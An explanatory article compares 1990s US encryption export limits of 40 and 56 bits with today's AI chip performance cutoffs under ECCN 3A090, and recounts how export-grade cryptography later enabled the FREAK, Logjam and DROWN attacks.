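# 1990s encryption key-length export limits as a precedent for AI chip performance cutoffs

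## What were the key-length limits, and what is a chip performance cutoff?

During the 1990s, the United States let companies export encryption products freely only if the products used short keys, at first of 40 bits and later of 56. Exporting products with longer keys generally required a licence, which the government could refuse. Since October 2022, the US government has set comparable numerical performance cutoffs for the chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A chip whose rated performance reaches the cutoff needs a licence for export to a number of countries, and a bill before Congress would also require verification of where such chips end up.

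### Keys, key length and brute-force search

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In symmetric encryption, the sender and receiver hold the same key. The sender's software combines the message with the key using a fixed procedure, called the algorithm, and the receiver's software uses the key to reverse the procedure. The key is a string of secret bits, each a 0 or a 1, and the key length is the number of bits. Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values.

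An eavesdropper who has the encrypted text but not the key can try every possible key until one produces readable text. This method, called brute-force search, takes computing power but no insight into the algorithm, and on average it finds the key after trying about half of the possibilities. Key length therefore sets an upper limit on the work an attacker has to do, though a badly designed algorithm may take less work to break. The table assumes a machine that tests one million keys per second.

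| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | about 1.1 trillion | about 13 days |
| 56 bits | about 72 quadrillion | about 2,300 years |
| 128 bits | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²⁵ years |

A 56-bit key is 16 bits longer than a 40-bit key, so trying every possible key takes 65,536 times as much work. A thousand machines, each testing a million keys per second, could try every 40-bit key in under twenty minutes and every 56-bit key in a little over two years. Trying every 128-bit key would be impractical even with a thousand machines.

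These figures apply only to symmetric keys. Public-key encryption, which uses one key to scramble a message and a different key to unscramble it, needs much longer keys for the same protection, and the export rules set separate limits for it.

### Licences, munitions and dual-use goods

An export licence is a government's permission to ship a given item to a given foreign recipient. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), an expert committee's review of US policy, an encryption licence covered a specified set of end uses and carried conditions, such as a ban on re-export to another country. The exporter had to write those conditions into the sales contract and take reasonable steps to enforce them.

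How hard an export licence was to get depended on which of two lists an item was on. The State Department administered the Munitions List, which covered arms, and the Commerce Department administered the Commerce Control List, which covered dual-use goods, meaning those with both military and civilian applications. Encryption began on the Munitions List because its buyers in the years after the Second World War were almost all military. Banks and software firms later became customers too, but an item still belonged on the Munitions List if it was "inherently military in character", whatever the buyer meant to do with it. The regulations covered any system or software capable of keeping information secret, so on their face they put an office program with a file-locking function in the same category as an army's cipher machine.

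The difference between the lists mattered to exporters. According to the National Research Council, the State Department had no deadline for deciding on an application and could refuse it on grounds as general as the national interest, and no court could review the decision. The Commerce Department had 120 days to decide and could refuse only on specific grounds. The law also required it to consider foreign availability, meaning whether buyers can get an equivalent product from a supplier the control does not cover. Most goods on its list needed no prior approval.

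Key length largely determined which of the two export regimes covered a product. The State Department generally released products with 40-bit keys to the Commerce list after a single review. Products with longer keys mostly stayed on the Munitions List, where each export needed its own decision. Inside the United States, companies could sell products with keys of any length.

The export controls were meant to protect signals intelligence, the gathering of intelligence from intercepted communications. The National Research Council concluded, partly from discussions with senior officials, that the controls had two main purposes. The first was only to delay the spread of strong encryption around the world, because senior intelligence officials accepted that their ability to read foreign traffic would shrink in the long run. The second was to help the government learn about the commercial market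 and have some influence over it, since a vendor that wanted to export had to explain its product to the government in detail.

The exemptions fit this account. Products that only checked a user's identity, or only detected tampering with data, moved to the Commerce list automatically. A foreign company's better password system does little to stop an agency from reading messages. The rules restricted products that kept data confidential, and for these a short key offered the government a compromise, because it kept out casual eavesdroppers while an agency with large computers could still hope to try every key.

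### How a chip performance cutoff works

A performance cutoff is a numerical threshold for chip performance above which a legal restriction or duty applies. The main US cutoff is on the same Commerce Control List, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now administers. Each entry has an export control classification number (ECCN), and advanced AI chips fall under ECCN 3A090. BIS first restricted their export to China in October 2022. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) notes that BIS officially introduced the current performance measure only in later regulations.

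That measure is total processing performance (TPP). BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is a chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and these operations make up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. The factor of 2 follows an industry convention of counting the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS usually equals the speed on the manufacturer's datasheet. The bit length is the number of bits in the larger of the two numbers being multiplied.

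For example, the A100, a data-centre chip from the US company Nvidia, has a peak of 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to its datasheet. That figure already includes the factor of 2, so multiplying it by the bit length of 16 gives 4,992, which is 4 per cent above the 3A090 threshold of 4,800.

The same datasheet shows why the formula includes bit length. With 8-bit numbers the A100 runs twice as fast, at 624 trillion operations per second, but 624 × 8 is again 4,992, so a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting the speed in shorter numbers. With 64-bit numbers the chip's specialised arithmetic units reach only 19.5 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of 1,248. When formats give different results, BIS uses the highest.

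A chip's TPP depends partly on which operations are counted, and BIS has settled this by convention. Nvidia also lists 624 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the A100 with "sparsity", a technique that skips some multiplications by zero. That figure would double the TPP to 9,984, but BIS counts only dense calculations, in which the chip skips nothing. TPP is also a theoretical peak and may be well above the speed a user gets in practice. Key length involves fewer such choices, because one can count the bits once the algorithm is known.

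A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also crosses the upper line if its performance density reaches 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. For a TPP of exactly 1,600, this means a die of about 270 square millimetres or less. A lower tier of 3A090 covers less powerful chips, starting at a TPP of 2,400, or 1,600 for denser designs. 3A090 does not cover a chip with a TPP below 4,800 if its maker neither designs nor markets it for data centres. A companion entry, 4A090, covers computers that contain a chip over the upper line, so a seller cannot avoid the control by shipping the chip inside a server (Federal Register, 2023).

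### The two jobs of a cutoff

A cutoff of this kind can determine who may buy a product. It can also determine which products must have a governance feature, which is a hardware, firmware or software function that helps verify or enforce rules about the chip. Existing US law uses chip performance cutoffs mainly to determine who may buy the chips.

The 3A090 line determines when an exporter needs a licence. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster's account of the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, describes where the requirement applies. It covers three groups of countries, including those under a US arms embargo, such as China. It now also covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for buyers headquartered in the US.

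Other cutoffs determine how officials review a licence application. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, covers exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Officials review these applications case by case if the exporter meets a list of conditions. They presume denial for chips above either figure. A chip such as Nvidia's H200 therefore needs a licence but falls below the cutoffs for presumed denial. The application also partly serves to gather information, as the National Research Council found the encryption controls did. The exporter must report the chip's detailed specifications and the number of units shipped to US customers, and an independent US laboratory must confirm the chip's capabilities.

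A cutoff can also apply to the combined performance of many chips. The November 2026 rule requires a licence when an exporter knows that chips will go to a data centre that provides companies headquartered in China, or in other embargoed countries, with more than 12 million TPP in total. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty text, lists the TPP of one Nvidia H100 as 15,824. By that figure, the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

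The case for chip features starts with a problem that performance cutoffs don't solve. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls assume that someone can verify where a chip is and who uses it after the sale, but provide no way to do so. The problem is large in practice. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. This has drawn policymakers' interest to location verification, a family of methods for determining a chip's physical location.

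The Chip Security Act would turn that interest into a legal duty. As introduced in the U.S. Congress in May 2025, the bill would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days from enactment to require location verification on covered products, including chips classified under 3A090. Because the bill uses this export classification, changing the 3A090 thresholds would change both who needs a licence and which chips need verification.

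The duty has since become looser. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a version that a House committee passed in March 2026. It allows a year and requires a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. Periodic audits at the buyer's site would count, so the requirement might not lead to any new function on the chip. The bill was not yet law in mid-November 2026. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists it among three chip-security bills being considered for the Senate's annual defence bill.

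*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses chips with built-in functions for verifying compliance with international rules. It uses 3A090 as a starting point for deciding which chips such a scheme should cover, but does not adopt its exact thresholds.

Key-length limits also came to be used both to restrict exports and to influence product design. The National Research Council records a 1995 proposal to move software with 64-bit keys to the more lenient Commerce list, provided that the keys were "properly escrowed". Key escrow, or key recovery, is a built-in way for a third party, such as a government, to obtain the key. The proposal would have let exporters use longer keys in return for including this feature, which the government wanted.

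### Why compare them?

The two controls are legally linked, since BIS still cites the 1996 executive order by which President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce list among the authorities for its January 2026 chip rule. More importantly for the comparison, each control ties a legal duty to one number whose practical effect changes as technology improves. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and faster computers can try them all sooner, so the strongest product a company could freely export protected its user less and less. Chips, meanwhile, have become powerful enough to exceed the threshold of 4,800 TPP. The A100 exceeded it by 4 per cent, and its successor, the H100, has more than three times the threshold TPP.

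## What did the 40-bit and 56-bit rules require?

The 40-bit limit dates from a compromise in July 1992. Software companies wanted to sell encryption abroad, but the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and deciphers foreign communications for the US government, wanted to keep reading foreign traffic. Representative Mel Levine had introduced a bill to allow the export of any encryption program already on commercial sale. According to Reason's *Code Words*, a magazine report from that autumn, the NSA then agreed to compromise, and the Bush administration concluded the deal with the Software Publishers Association, a trade body, on 17 July.

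The agreement covered programs that used either of two ciphers, RC2 and RC4, with a short key. Forty bits was the longest key the NSA would accept, Garfinkel reported in *NSA allows encryption*. RC2 and RC4 belonged to a Californian company, RSA Data Security, and vendors had to license them. Both accept keys of varying length, so a vendor could use 40-bit keys without designing a new cipher. Companies still had to ask permission to export other ciphers, and the State Department continued to bar mass-market programs that used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 56-bit cipher the government had adopted in the 1970s for its own unclassified data. Industry officials could meet the NSA twice a year to argue for looser rules.

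Reason described the earlier regime as an effective ban. The National Research Council's chronology describes a less strict one, in which the State Department had been moving some mass-market encryption software to the Commerce list case by case since 1990. The 1992 agreement gave companies requirements they could follow with a good idea of the outcome.

### The conditions attached to 40 bits

The State Department set out the technical criteria in October 1992. According to the National Research Council, a mass-market program moved to the Commerce list automatically if it met these main conditions:

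- It encrypted data with RC2 or RC4, using a key of 40 bits.
- If it contained both ciphers, no data passed through both.
- Neither the user nor another program could alter the cipher, the key length or the way the program managed keys.
- It exchanged keys using a public key of at most 512 bits, a symmetric key of at most 64 bits, or both.

The second condition closed an obvious way round the limit. Encrypting a message with RC2 under one 40-bit key and then with RC4 under another gives 2⁸⁰ possible pairs of keys. An attacker can use a known shortcut to avoid trying every pair, but must store about a trillion intermediate results. The third condition stopped a vendor from shipping a 40-bit program that the customer could switch to a longer key after delivery.

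The public-key limit concerned a different way to break the encryption. Programs of this kind generally use public-key encryption only to send the short symmetric key that encrypts the message. In the RSA system, the length of a public key is the length of its modulus, a large number made by multiplying two primes. Anyone who can factor the modulus can work out the private key. Factoring a 512-bit modulus was much harder than finding a 40-bit key by brute force, but it let an attacker read every message sent under that public key rather than just one.

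Vendors also had to pass a "vector test". The State Department sent the vendor sample data and a random key, the vendor encrypted the data with its product, and the department compared the result with the known answer. The test could confirm that the program ran the approved cipher correctly, but not that users were unable to change the settings. The Commerce Department took over these criteria in December 1996 and kept them almost word for word. Its rule, printed in the Federal Register (1996), also required a letter explaining how the vendor had written the software to prevent such changes.

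The same rule gave officials seven working days to review a program that met all the criteria and fifteen to review other mass-market encryption software, for which it specified no cipher or key length. For a fifteen-day review, the vendor had to send a copy of its request to a post-office box at Annapolis Junction, Maryland, next to the army base where the NSA has its headquarters. A quick review did not guarantee release, and a product that failed still needed a licence.

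Release from the Munitions List usually covered only object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Source code, which programmers can easily read and modify, generally stayed on the list. According to the National Research Council, the State Department and the NSA also claimed control over programs that contained no encryption but had a "socket" into which users could plug their own. The regulations did not mention such programs, but vendors generally understood the practice and did not challenge it.

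### Who decided, and how much they published

The State Department formally decided which products needed a licence and how to treat them, but it relied "almost entirely" on the NSA to make those decisions, according to two export lawyers, Altman and McGlone, in *Demystifying U.S. Encryption Export Controls*. State sometimes overrode the NSA, but in the cases they describe, it refused exports, often to China, that the NSA had been willing to approve. State also consulted Commerce and Defense, as well as the NSA, before ruling that a disk of cryptographic source code would stay under its control, according to its *Request for Commodity Jurisdiction Determination* (1994).

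Exporters could read some of the rules. The State Department published the 40-bit criteria in its newsletter, *Defense Trade News*, rather than in the Federal Register, where agencies publish their regulations, so it could change them without asking for public comment. The regulations themselves listed some exceptions, including one that allowed keys of any length in products designed only for banking machines and money transactions.

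Other exceptions were customary and not written into any regulation. The National Research Council found that US-controlled firms abroad, and banks of any nationality, could generally get licences to use encryption stronger than 40 bits for their own communications. Officials often approved 56-bit DES, but no regulation specified how strong the encryption could be. Vendors often could not find out in advance whether a foreign customer counted as US-controlled. The munitions law also let the government classify its reasons for a particular decision, and the Council concluded that vendors had few clear guidelines for designing a product they could be confident of exporting.

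The council's committee found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was most likely a political compromise. Many outsiders assumed that the NSA would release only encryption it could easily break. The committee observed that if users therefore treated every exportable key length as inadequate, no agreed limit could satisfy them. Eugene Spafford, a computer security expert whom Garfinkel interviewed, offered two explanations for the agreement. One was that the NSA could easily break what it released, and the other was that it wanted encryption to be difficult or expensive to use.

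### The proposal for a rising threshold

In 1996 the National Research Council recommended raising the limit to 56 bits. Products using DES would qualify for the Commerce list automatically, as 40-bit RC2 and RC4 products already did, and officials would consider other ciphers of similar strength case by case. The proposal kept the ban on encrypting data more than once within a product, so vendors would have to prevent users from applying DES three times, a much stronger method called triple-DES. It allowed longer public keys, and the committee suggested about 1,024 bits to protect a 56-bit key. Vendors would have to give the government full technical specifications, including source code, under a nondisclosure agreement.

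The committee chose DES partly because researchers had studied the cipher in public for 20 years without finding a practical shortcut for breaking it. Vendors could also use it without paying a fee, and foreign buyers knew the name and regarded 40-bit products as weak. The committee accepted that intelligence agencies would probably be able to read fewer important messages if more people used DES. It judged that the gain in general security outweighed this loss, partly because many of the foreign users of greatest interest to the agencies would not buy American encryption anyway.

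It also recommended that the government raise the threshold periodically as technology advanced, but it gave no timetable or formula. The committee assumed that computing speed for a given price doubled every 18 months, which suggests adding one bit every 18 months to keep the cost of a brute-force search constant. That comes to four bits between 1992 and 1998. Faster computers therefore accounted for a small part of the proposed 16-bit increase, and most of it corrected a limit that customers already thought too low.

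The Clinton administration allowed exports of 56-bit encryption from the end of 1996, but only for two years and only by companies that promised to work on key recovery. Neither that rule nor its replacement in 1998 included a schedule for raising the limit further.

### Executive Order 13026 and the move to Commerce

The administration went further on jurisdiction than the committee, which had wanted to keep the strongest products on the Munitions List. In a memorandum of 15 November 1996, Clinton (1996) removed all encryption products from that list except those made specifically for military use. Executive Order 13026, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton 1996), set the terms on which the Commerce Department would control the transferred products.

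The order removed much of the advantage that exporters had expected from the Commerce list. Commerce usually had to consider whether comparable products were available abroad, but the order made this optional for encryption, on the ground that exports could harm national security even if they were. It added that the government could not discuss the facts about foreign products in public or in court without exposing classified information. The Justice Department gained a vote on the committees that reviewed encryption exports. The Commerce rules generally exempted published software, but encryption software lost this exemption because the order directed officials to control it for what it could do, regardless of any information it might convey to a reader.

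The Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration (BXA), the forerunner of BIS, put the order into effect on 30 December 1996. Its Federal Register rule required a licence for encryption exports to every country except Canada, unless a product qualified for one of several easier routes. Mass-market 40-bit software could go through the seven-day review. Companies could export products with keys of up to 56 bits under a licence exception until 31 December 1998 if they filed a satisfactory key-recovery plan and BXA renewed its approval every six months. Products that already included key recovery could use keys of any length. The rule also required Americans to get a licence before helping foreigners develop controlled encryption products, though teaching cryptography did not in itself count as such help.

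*President Takes First Steps Towards Clipper 3.1.1* (1996), a bulletin from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, argued that the changes barely altered the underlying rules. This was largely true for a company selling ordinary 40-bit software, because the ciphers and limits stayed the same. But the procedure was more open, since the criteria were now published in the Federal Register and BXA invited comments on them, although the rule took effect before anyone could reply.

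### The 1998 relaxation

Banks benefited first, when the Commerce Department announced in May 1997 that it would approve, after a single review, products of any key length designed specifically for financial transactions. According to the Congressional Research Service overview *Encryption Export Controls*, banks could also get strong general-purpose products for two years if the producers agreed to develop recoverable versions.

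In September 1998 the administration announced a broader change, and BXA issued the rule on 31 December, the day the two-year permission for 56-bit products ran out. Companies no longer needed a key-recovery plan to export 56-bit products (Federal Register, 1998). After a technical review, they could sell them anywhere except Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. A vendor whose 40-bit mass-market software BXA had already released could upgrade it to 56 bits without another review. Public keys could now be up to 1,024 bits long, according to FindLaw's *Summary of Encryption Policy Update*.

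The rule treated components more strictly. Encryption chips and software toolkits, which a buyer could build into other products, generally needed a licence even at 56 bits. The main exception was exports to foreign subsidiaries of US companies.

Above 56 bits, the outcome depended largely on the customer. US companies could send products of any key length to their own subsidiaries for internal use, except in the seven excluded countries. In a list of approved countries, several other groups could also receive them after a technical review:

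- Insurance companies joined banks in the category of financial institutions.
- Health and medical organisations qualified, but foreign military health bodies and foreign biochemical and pharmaceutical manufacturers did not.
- Online merchants could use long keys to buy and sell goods, but not to carry messages between customers. Foreign governments and companies dealing in munitions could not use this exception.

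An insurer in an approved country could therefore buy a 128-bit product without the licence that a newspaper in the same city would need. Key length still determined whether the government asked who the customer was, but it no longer restricted what eligible groups such as insurers could buy.

### The limits agreed with other countries

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries that coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods. Before December 1998, its common control list did not cover mass-market encryption software of any key length. An American vendor could therefore face a 40-bit limit under US export rules while a foreign competitor faced none under the shared rules, though individual members could still impose their own limits.

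On 3 December 1998 the 33 members agreed on new limits in Vienna. They freed all products with keys of up to 56 bits and extended the mass-market exemption to hardware, but capped the exemption at 64 bits. Mass-market software with longer keys came under control for the first time. The US Information Service release *U.S. Praises Encryption Controls Decision* (1998) welcomed this as closing "a significant loophole". The German government presented the same agreement as a relaxation. Its statement, circulated as *German Government Declares Victory over US at Wassenaar* (1998), stressed that members had not adopted a key-recovery requirement. The agreement loosened the rules for short keys and tightened them for long keys in mass-market software, so both descriptions fit. It also left licensing to each member government.

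*Wassenaar summary (and a funny new loophole)* (Möller, 1998) gives the new lists' companion limits for products outside the mass-market category. Public keys could have up to 512 bits in systems such as RSA and up to 112 bits in elliptic-curve systems, which need shorter keys for the same protection. The lists exempted software that anyone could pass on without restriction, whereas the US rules still controlled encryption software that its author had published.

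Möller also noticed a drafting error. The lists defined a symmetric algorithm as one that uses an identical key to encrypt and decrypt. A cipher with two different but related secret keys would fall outside that definition, so the 64-bit limit would not apply. By this reading, a mass-market product could use such a cipher with a 128-bit key, alongside 2,048-bit RSA, and remain uncontrolled.

The United States took more than a year to write the 64-bit mass-market limit into its own regulations. BXA added it in January 2000, in the same rule that lifted most key-length limits. Wassenaar members later dropped the mass-market limit too (Federal Register, 2002).

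The table lists the main limits in order of date.

| Date | Key-length limit | Main conditions | Legal source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1992 | 40 bits; public keys 512 bits | Mass-market software using RC2 or RC4; no double encryption; no user changes; vector test | State Department criteria, *Defense Trade News*, October 1992 |
| 30 December 1996 | 40 bits; public keys 512 bits | Same criteria; seven-day review | Executive Order 13026; Commerce rule, 61 Fed. Reg. 68572 |
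| 30 December 1996 | 56 bits, until 31 December 1998 | Key-recovery plan; renewal every six months | Same order and rule |
| 3 December 1998 | 56 bits; 64 bits for mass-market products | Each member government applies the limits through its own law | Wassenaar dual-use list |
| 31 December 1998 | 56 bits; no limit for certain customers | Technical review; seven countries excluded | Commerce rule, 63 Fed. Reg. 72156 |

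## What did companies build to stay under the limit, and what became of it?

The export limit counted only the secret bits of a key, so a company could keep a cipher built for longer keys if an eavesdropper had no more than 40 bits left to guess. Netscape and IBM both weakened strong products this way. Many web servers still accepted Netscape's weakened encryption more than fifteen years after the United States lifted most of the limits. In 2015 and 2016, researchers showed that attackers could use it against people whose own software was up to date.

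### Making a 128-bit key worth 40 bits

Netscape, which made one of the first popular web browsers, designed the Secure Sockets Layer (SSL) to encrypt traffic between a browser and a website. SSL's successor, Transport Layer Security (TLS), now encrypts traffic for any web address that begins with "https". Each connection starts with a handshake, in which the browser and the server agree on a secret key and a cipher suite, a named combination of algorithms and key lengths. According to the cryptographer Matthew Green's *Attack of the week* (2015), SSL's designers used this negotiation to let American servers offer strong encryption to domestic browsers and weak encryption to exported ones.

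Hickman (1995), in *The SSL Protocol*, set out how version 2.0 handled an exported browser. For a 128-bit cipher, the procedure was as follows:

1. The browser generated a random master key of 16 bytes, or 128 bits.
2. It sent 11 of those bytes to the server without encrypting them.
3. It encrypted the other 5 bytes with the server's public key and sent those too.
4. The server decrypted the 5 bytes and joined them to the 11. Both sides then derived their working keys from all 16.

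In an export connection, an eavesdropper could read 88 of the key's 128 bits and had to search for only the remaining 40. In a domestic connection, the browser encrypted the whole key, and the specification treated any unencrypted key bytes as an error.

The 88 public bits still gave some protection. Because they changed with each new master key, an attacker had to run a new search for each key and could not compute the results for all 2⁴⁰ secret values once and reuse the table for every later connection.

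SSL 3.0 reached the same strength by a different method. Mozilla's *Export Client SSL Connection Details* traces a sample connection in which the browser and server use the RC4 cipher with a 128-bit key derived from 40 secret bits. They agreed on a long secret, then cut the resulting key to 40 bits and stretched it back to 128 by mixing in random values they had already exchanged unencrypted. The cipher ran with a full-length key, but anyone who had recorded the handshake could repeat the stretching for each of the 2⁴⁰ possibilities.

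The 512-bit cap on public keys also affected this exchange, because many American sites had certificates with longer keys. When an exported browser connected to one of these sites, the server created a temporary 512-bit key, signed it with its long-term key and sent it in an additional handshake message. The best-known attack on export-grade encryption later exploited that message.

IBM had a different product to weaken. Its equipment used the 56-bit cipher DES, and in 1992 its engineers developed the Commercial Data Masking Facility (CDMF) to reduce DES to 40 bits. CDMF takes an ordinary DES key and shortens it before use:

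1. It scrambles the key by combining it with an encrypted copy of itself, made with a fixed and published DES key.
2. It sets 24 of the 64 stored bits to zero. DES ignores 8 of these anyway, so the step removes 16 of the 56 bits that matter.
3. It encrypts the result with a second fixed key and uses the output as the DES key for the message.

The last step spreads the 40 surviving bits across what looks like a normal key. An attacker who knows the procedure only has to try the keys it produces from the 2⁴⁰ possible inputs. CDMF still encrypts messages with ordinary DES, so a manufacturer could keep its DES hardware and change only how it prepared keys. CDMF did not qualify for the automatic release described earlier, because those criteria named only RC2 and RC4.

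### Strong encryption for approved websites

After the Commerce Department agreed in 1997 to let banks use long keys, browser makers needed a way to give foreign customers strong encryption with their bank and weak encryption elsewhere. Microsoft's solution was called Server-Gated Cryptography, and Netscape's was International Step-Up.

Netscape and Microsoft both included 128-bit encryption in their export browsers but left it off by default. The browser offered only weak cipher suites in its first message. If the server replied with a special certificate, the browser sent a second offer with the strong suites. Microsoft's browser sent this offer as soon as it had checked the certificate, while Netscape's finished setting up the weak connection first.

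In practice, the companies that issued the special certificates came to decide who could have strong encryption. Browsers accepted these certificates from only a few issuers, which could charge more for them. At first only financial institutions qualified. Online merchants, insurers and healthcare organisations joined them in 1999, and the restriction ended in January 2000. Some issuers kept selling the certificates at a premium for years afterwards to sites that wanted to serve visitors with old export browsers. This gave those visitors one less reason to replace browsers that had many other security flaws.

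### The cost of two editions

Netscape published a US edition of its browser with 128-bit symmetric keys and public keys of 1,024 bits or more, and an international edition limited to 40-bit symmetric keys and 512-bit public keys. A company with two editions had to build, test and distribute both, and keep foreigners from downloading the stronger one. Lotus faced the same choice with its Notes office program before it adopted an arrangement that gave the US government part of each foreign customer's key. Some firms moved the work abroad instead. According to *Attack of the week*, RSA Security hired foreign developers to write encryption software because importing strong encryption was easier than exporting it.

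The export rules weakened domestic security as well. The US edition of Netscape's browser was enough trouble to get that most users, even in the United States, ended up with the weaker international one. Vendors could also avoid the expense of two editions by selling the weak one everywhere. The National Research Council's committee found in 1996 that export controls had made products with strong encryption less available in the United States.

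The limits also created a security risk for servers, though the harm came later. An American site with foreign visitors had to accept weak cipher suites as well as strong ones, so the software libraries that handled SSL needed code for both. TLS 1.1, published in 2006, formally retired the export suites, and the major browsers eventually stopped offering them, but the code stayed in the libraries and many servers left the old suites enabled. The suites appeared harmless as long as no modern browser requested them.

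### FREAK: forcing a modern browser onto a 512-bit key

On 3 March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK, short for "factoring RSA export keys". They had found it with a tool that sent handshake messages to TLS libraries in the wrong order and checked whether the libraries rejected them (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2017, *A Messy State of the Union*). Six of the eight libraries they tested had serious flaws.

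FREAK needs an attacker who can alter traffic between the browser and the server, for example by controlling a Wi-Fi access point. It proceeds in these steps:

1. The browser asks the server for ordinary RSA encryption.
2. The attacker changes the request so that it asks for export-grade RSA.
3. The server replies with its temporary 512-bit key, signed with its long-term key.
4. The attacker relabels the reply as ordinary RSA and passes the short key on to the browser.
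5. The browser should reject the key, because an ordinary RSA handshake contains no such message. A vulnerable browser accepts it and uses it in place of the longer key in the server's certificate.
6. The browser encrypts the connection's master secret with the short key. The attacker, who has factored the 512-bit modulus and so has the private key, decrypts it.

From then on the attacker can read and change everything the two sides send. The signature does not help, because the server really did sign that key. TLS also requires each side to end the handshake by sending a code computed from the master secret and all the messages it has seen. The browser and the server have seen different messages, so the codes would normally expose the tampering, but an attacker who has the master secret can forge the code the browser expects.

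Factoring an export key takes far longer than a browser will wait, but many servers reused their keys. Creating a new RSA key for every connection takes a noticeable amount of computing, so common server software made one export key at startup and kept it until the next restart. An attacker could therefore factor the key in advance and then intercept connections for days. According to *Attack of the week*, Nadia Heninger of the University of Pennsylvania factored several such keys on rented Amazon computers. Each took about seven and a half hours and cost $104.

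The researchers demonstrated the attack on the NSA's public website, which still accepted export keys. The agency had outsourced the site to Akamai, which serves web pages for many organisations, so the weak configuration was Akamai's. Vulnerable browsers included Safari, Internet Explorer, Opera and several versions of Chrome.

Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the public internet to count the servers at risk. On the day of the announcement, 26.3 per cent of all HTTPS servers accepted export-grade RSA, as did 36.7 per cent of those whose certificates browsers trusted. About a week later, the share among servers with trusted certificates had fallen to 6.5 per cent, but among the million most popular domains it had fallen only from 9.6 to 8.5 per cent. The difference is probably due to who ran the servers. Content delivery networks accounted for most of the exposed sites with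 trusted certificates, and one such company could fix a very large number of servers at once. Elsewhere, each site's operator had to notice the problem and act.

### Logjam and DROWN

Browser makers could stop FREAK by correcting a programming error. Logjam, which researchers announced in May 2015, exploited a flaw in the TLS protocol itself. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) explains that it targets Diffie-Hellman key exchange, in which two parties build a shared secret from numbers they send in the open. Both parties calculate with an agreed large prime, which the export suites limited to 512 bits.

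As in FREAK, the attacker changes the browser's request so that it asks for the export version. The server signs and returns a 512-bit prime, but the signature does not cover the name of the cipher suite, so the browser cannot tell that the server has selected export-grade encryption. Even a correctly written browser would go ahead unless it separately rejected short primes.

The attacker must then solve a discrete logarithm problem to recover the server's private number. This is harder than factoring for keys of equal length, but most of the work depends only on the prime, so it needs to be done only once per prime. Ninety-two per cent of the popular sites that accepted export Diffie-Hellman used one of two primes. The more common one, used by 82 per cent, was built into many versions of the Apache web server. After a week of computing for each prime, partly with idle time on 2,000 to 3,000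 processor cores, Adrian and colleagues could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. Some programs would wait that long, and the researchers could keep Firefox waiting by sending it warning messages that reset its timer.

The attack worked against about 45,100 sites, or 8.4 per cent of the HTTPS sites among the million most popular domains. Only 118 sites would use a 512-bit prime without an attacker's interference. The attack worked against so many more because their servers would still agree to use export-grade Diffie-Hellman.

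In March 2016, *DROWN* (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues) described an attack that worked even if the victim's browser refused weak encryption. The attack used SSL 2.0, the protocol in which exported browsers disclosed 11 of their 16 key bytes. Modern browsers had abandoned SSL 2.0, but 17 per cent of HTTPS servers still supported it. If a server used the same RSA key for SSL 2.0 and modern TLS, an attacker could use the old protocol to decrypt recorded traffic from the new one.

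The attacker records about 1,000 TLS connections, each beginning with a secret that the browser encrypted with the server's RSA key. The attacker then alters these encrypted secrets mathematically and sends them to the server as though they were SSL 2.0 export keys. The server decrypts each one and immediately replies with a message encrypted under the resulting key. Only 5 bytes of that key are secret, so the attacker can find it by brute-force search. If the decrypted text has the right format, the key contains part of it. Otherwise, the server substitutes a random key to hide the failure, but the attacker can detect this by sending the same message twice and getting two different keys.

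After about 40,000 such connections and 2⁵⁰ trial encryptions, the attacker can decrypt one of the 1,000 recorded connections. The trial encryptions take roughly a thousand times the work of one 40-bit search. Aviram and colleagues did this in under eight hours on rented computers, for $440. A single connection may be enough, since it can contain a password. With a longer secret key, the attacker could not have read the server's answers this way.

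The researchers estimated that 33 per cent of HTTPS servers were vulnerable, nearly twice the share that supported SSL 2.0. Many organisations used one RSA key for several machines, so an old mail server could expose a carefully configured website. A bug in the OpenSSL library from 1998 to early 2015 allowed a faster version of the attack, which took less than a minute on one processor core. This faster attack worked against 26 per cent of HTTPS servers.

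| Attack | What was left over from the export rules | HTTPS servers exposed at disclosure | Measured cost or time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK, March 2015 | 512-bit RSA keys | 26.3% of all; 36.7% of those with trusted certificates | $104 and 7.5 hours per key, reusable until the server restarts |
| Logjam, May 2015 | 512-bit Diffie-Hellman primes | 8.4% of sites in the top million domains; 3.4% of those with trusted certificates | One week per prime, then about 70 seconds per connection |
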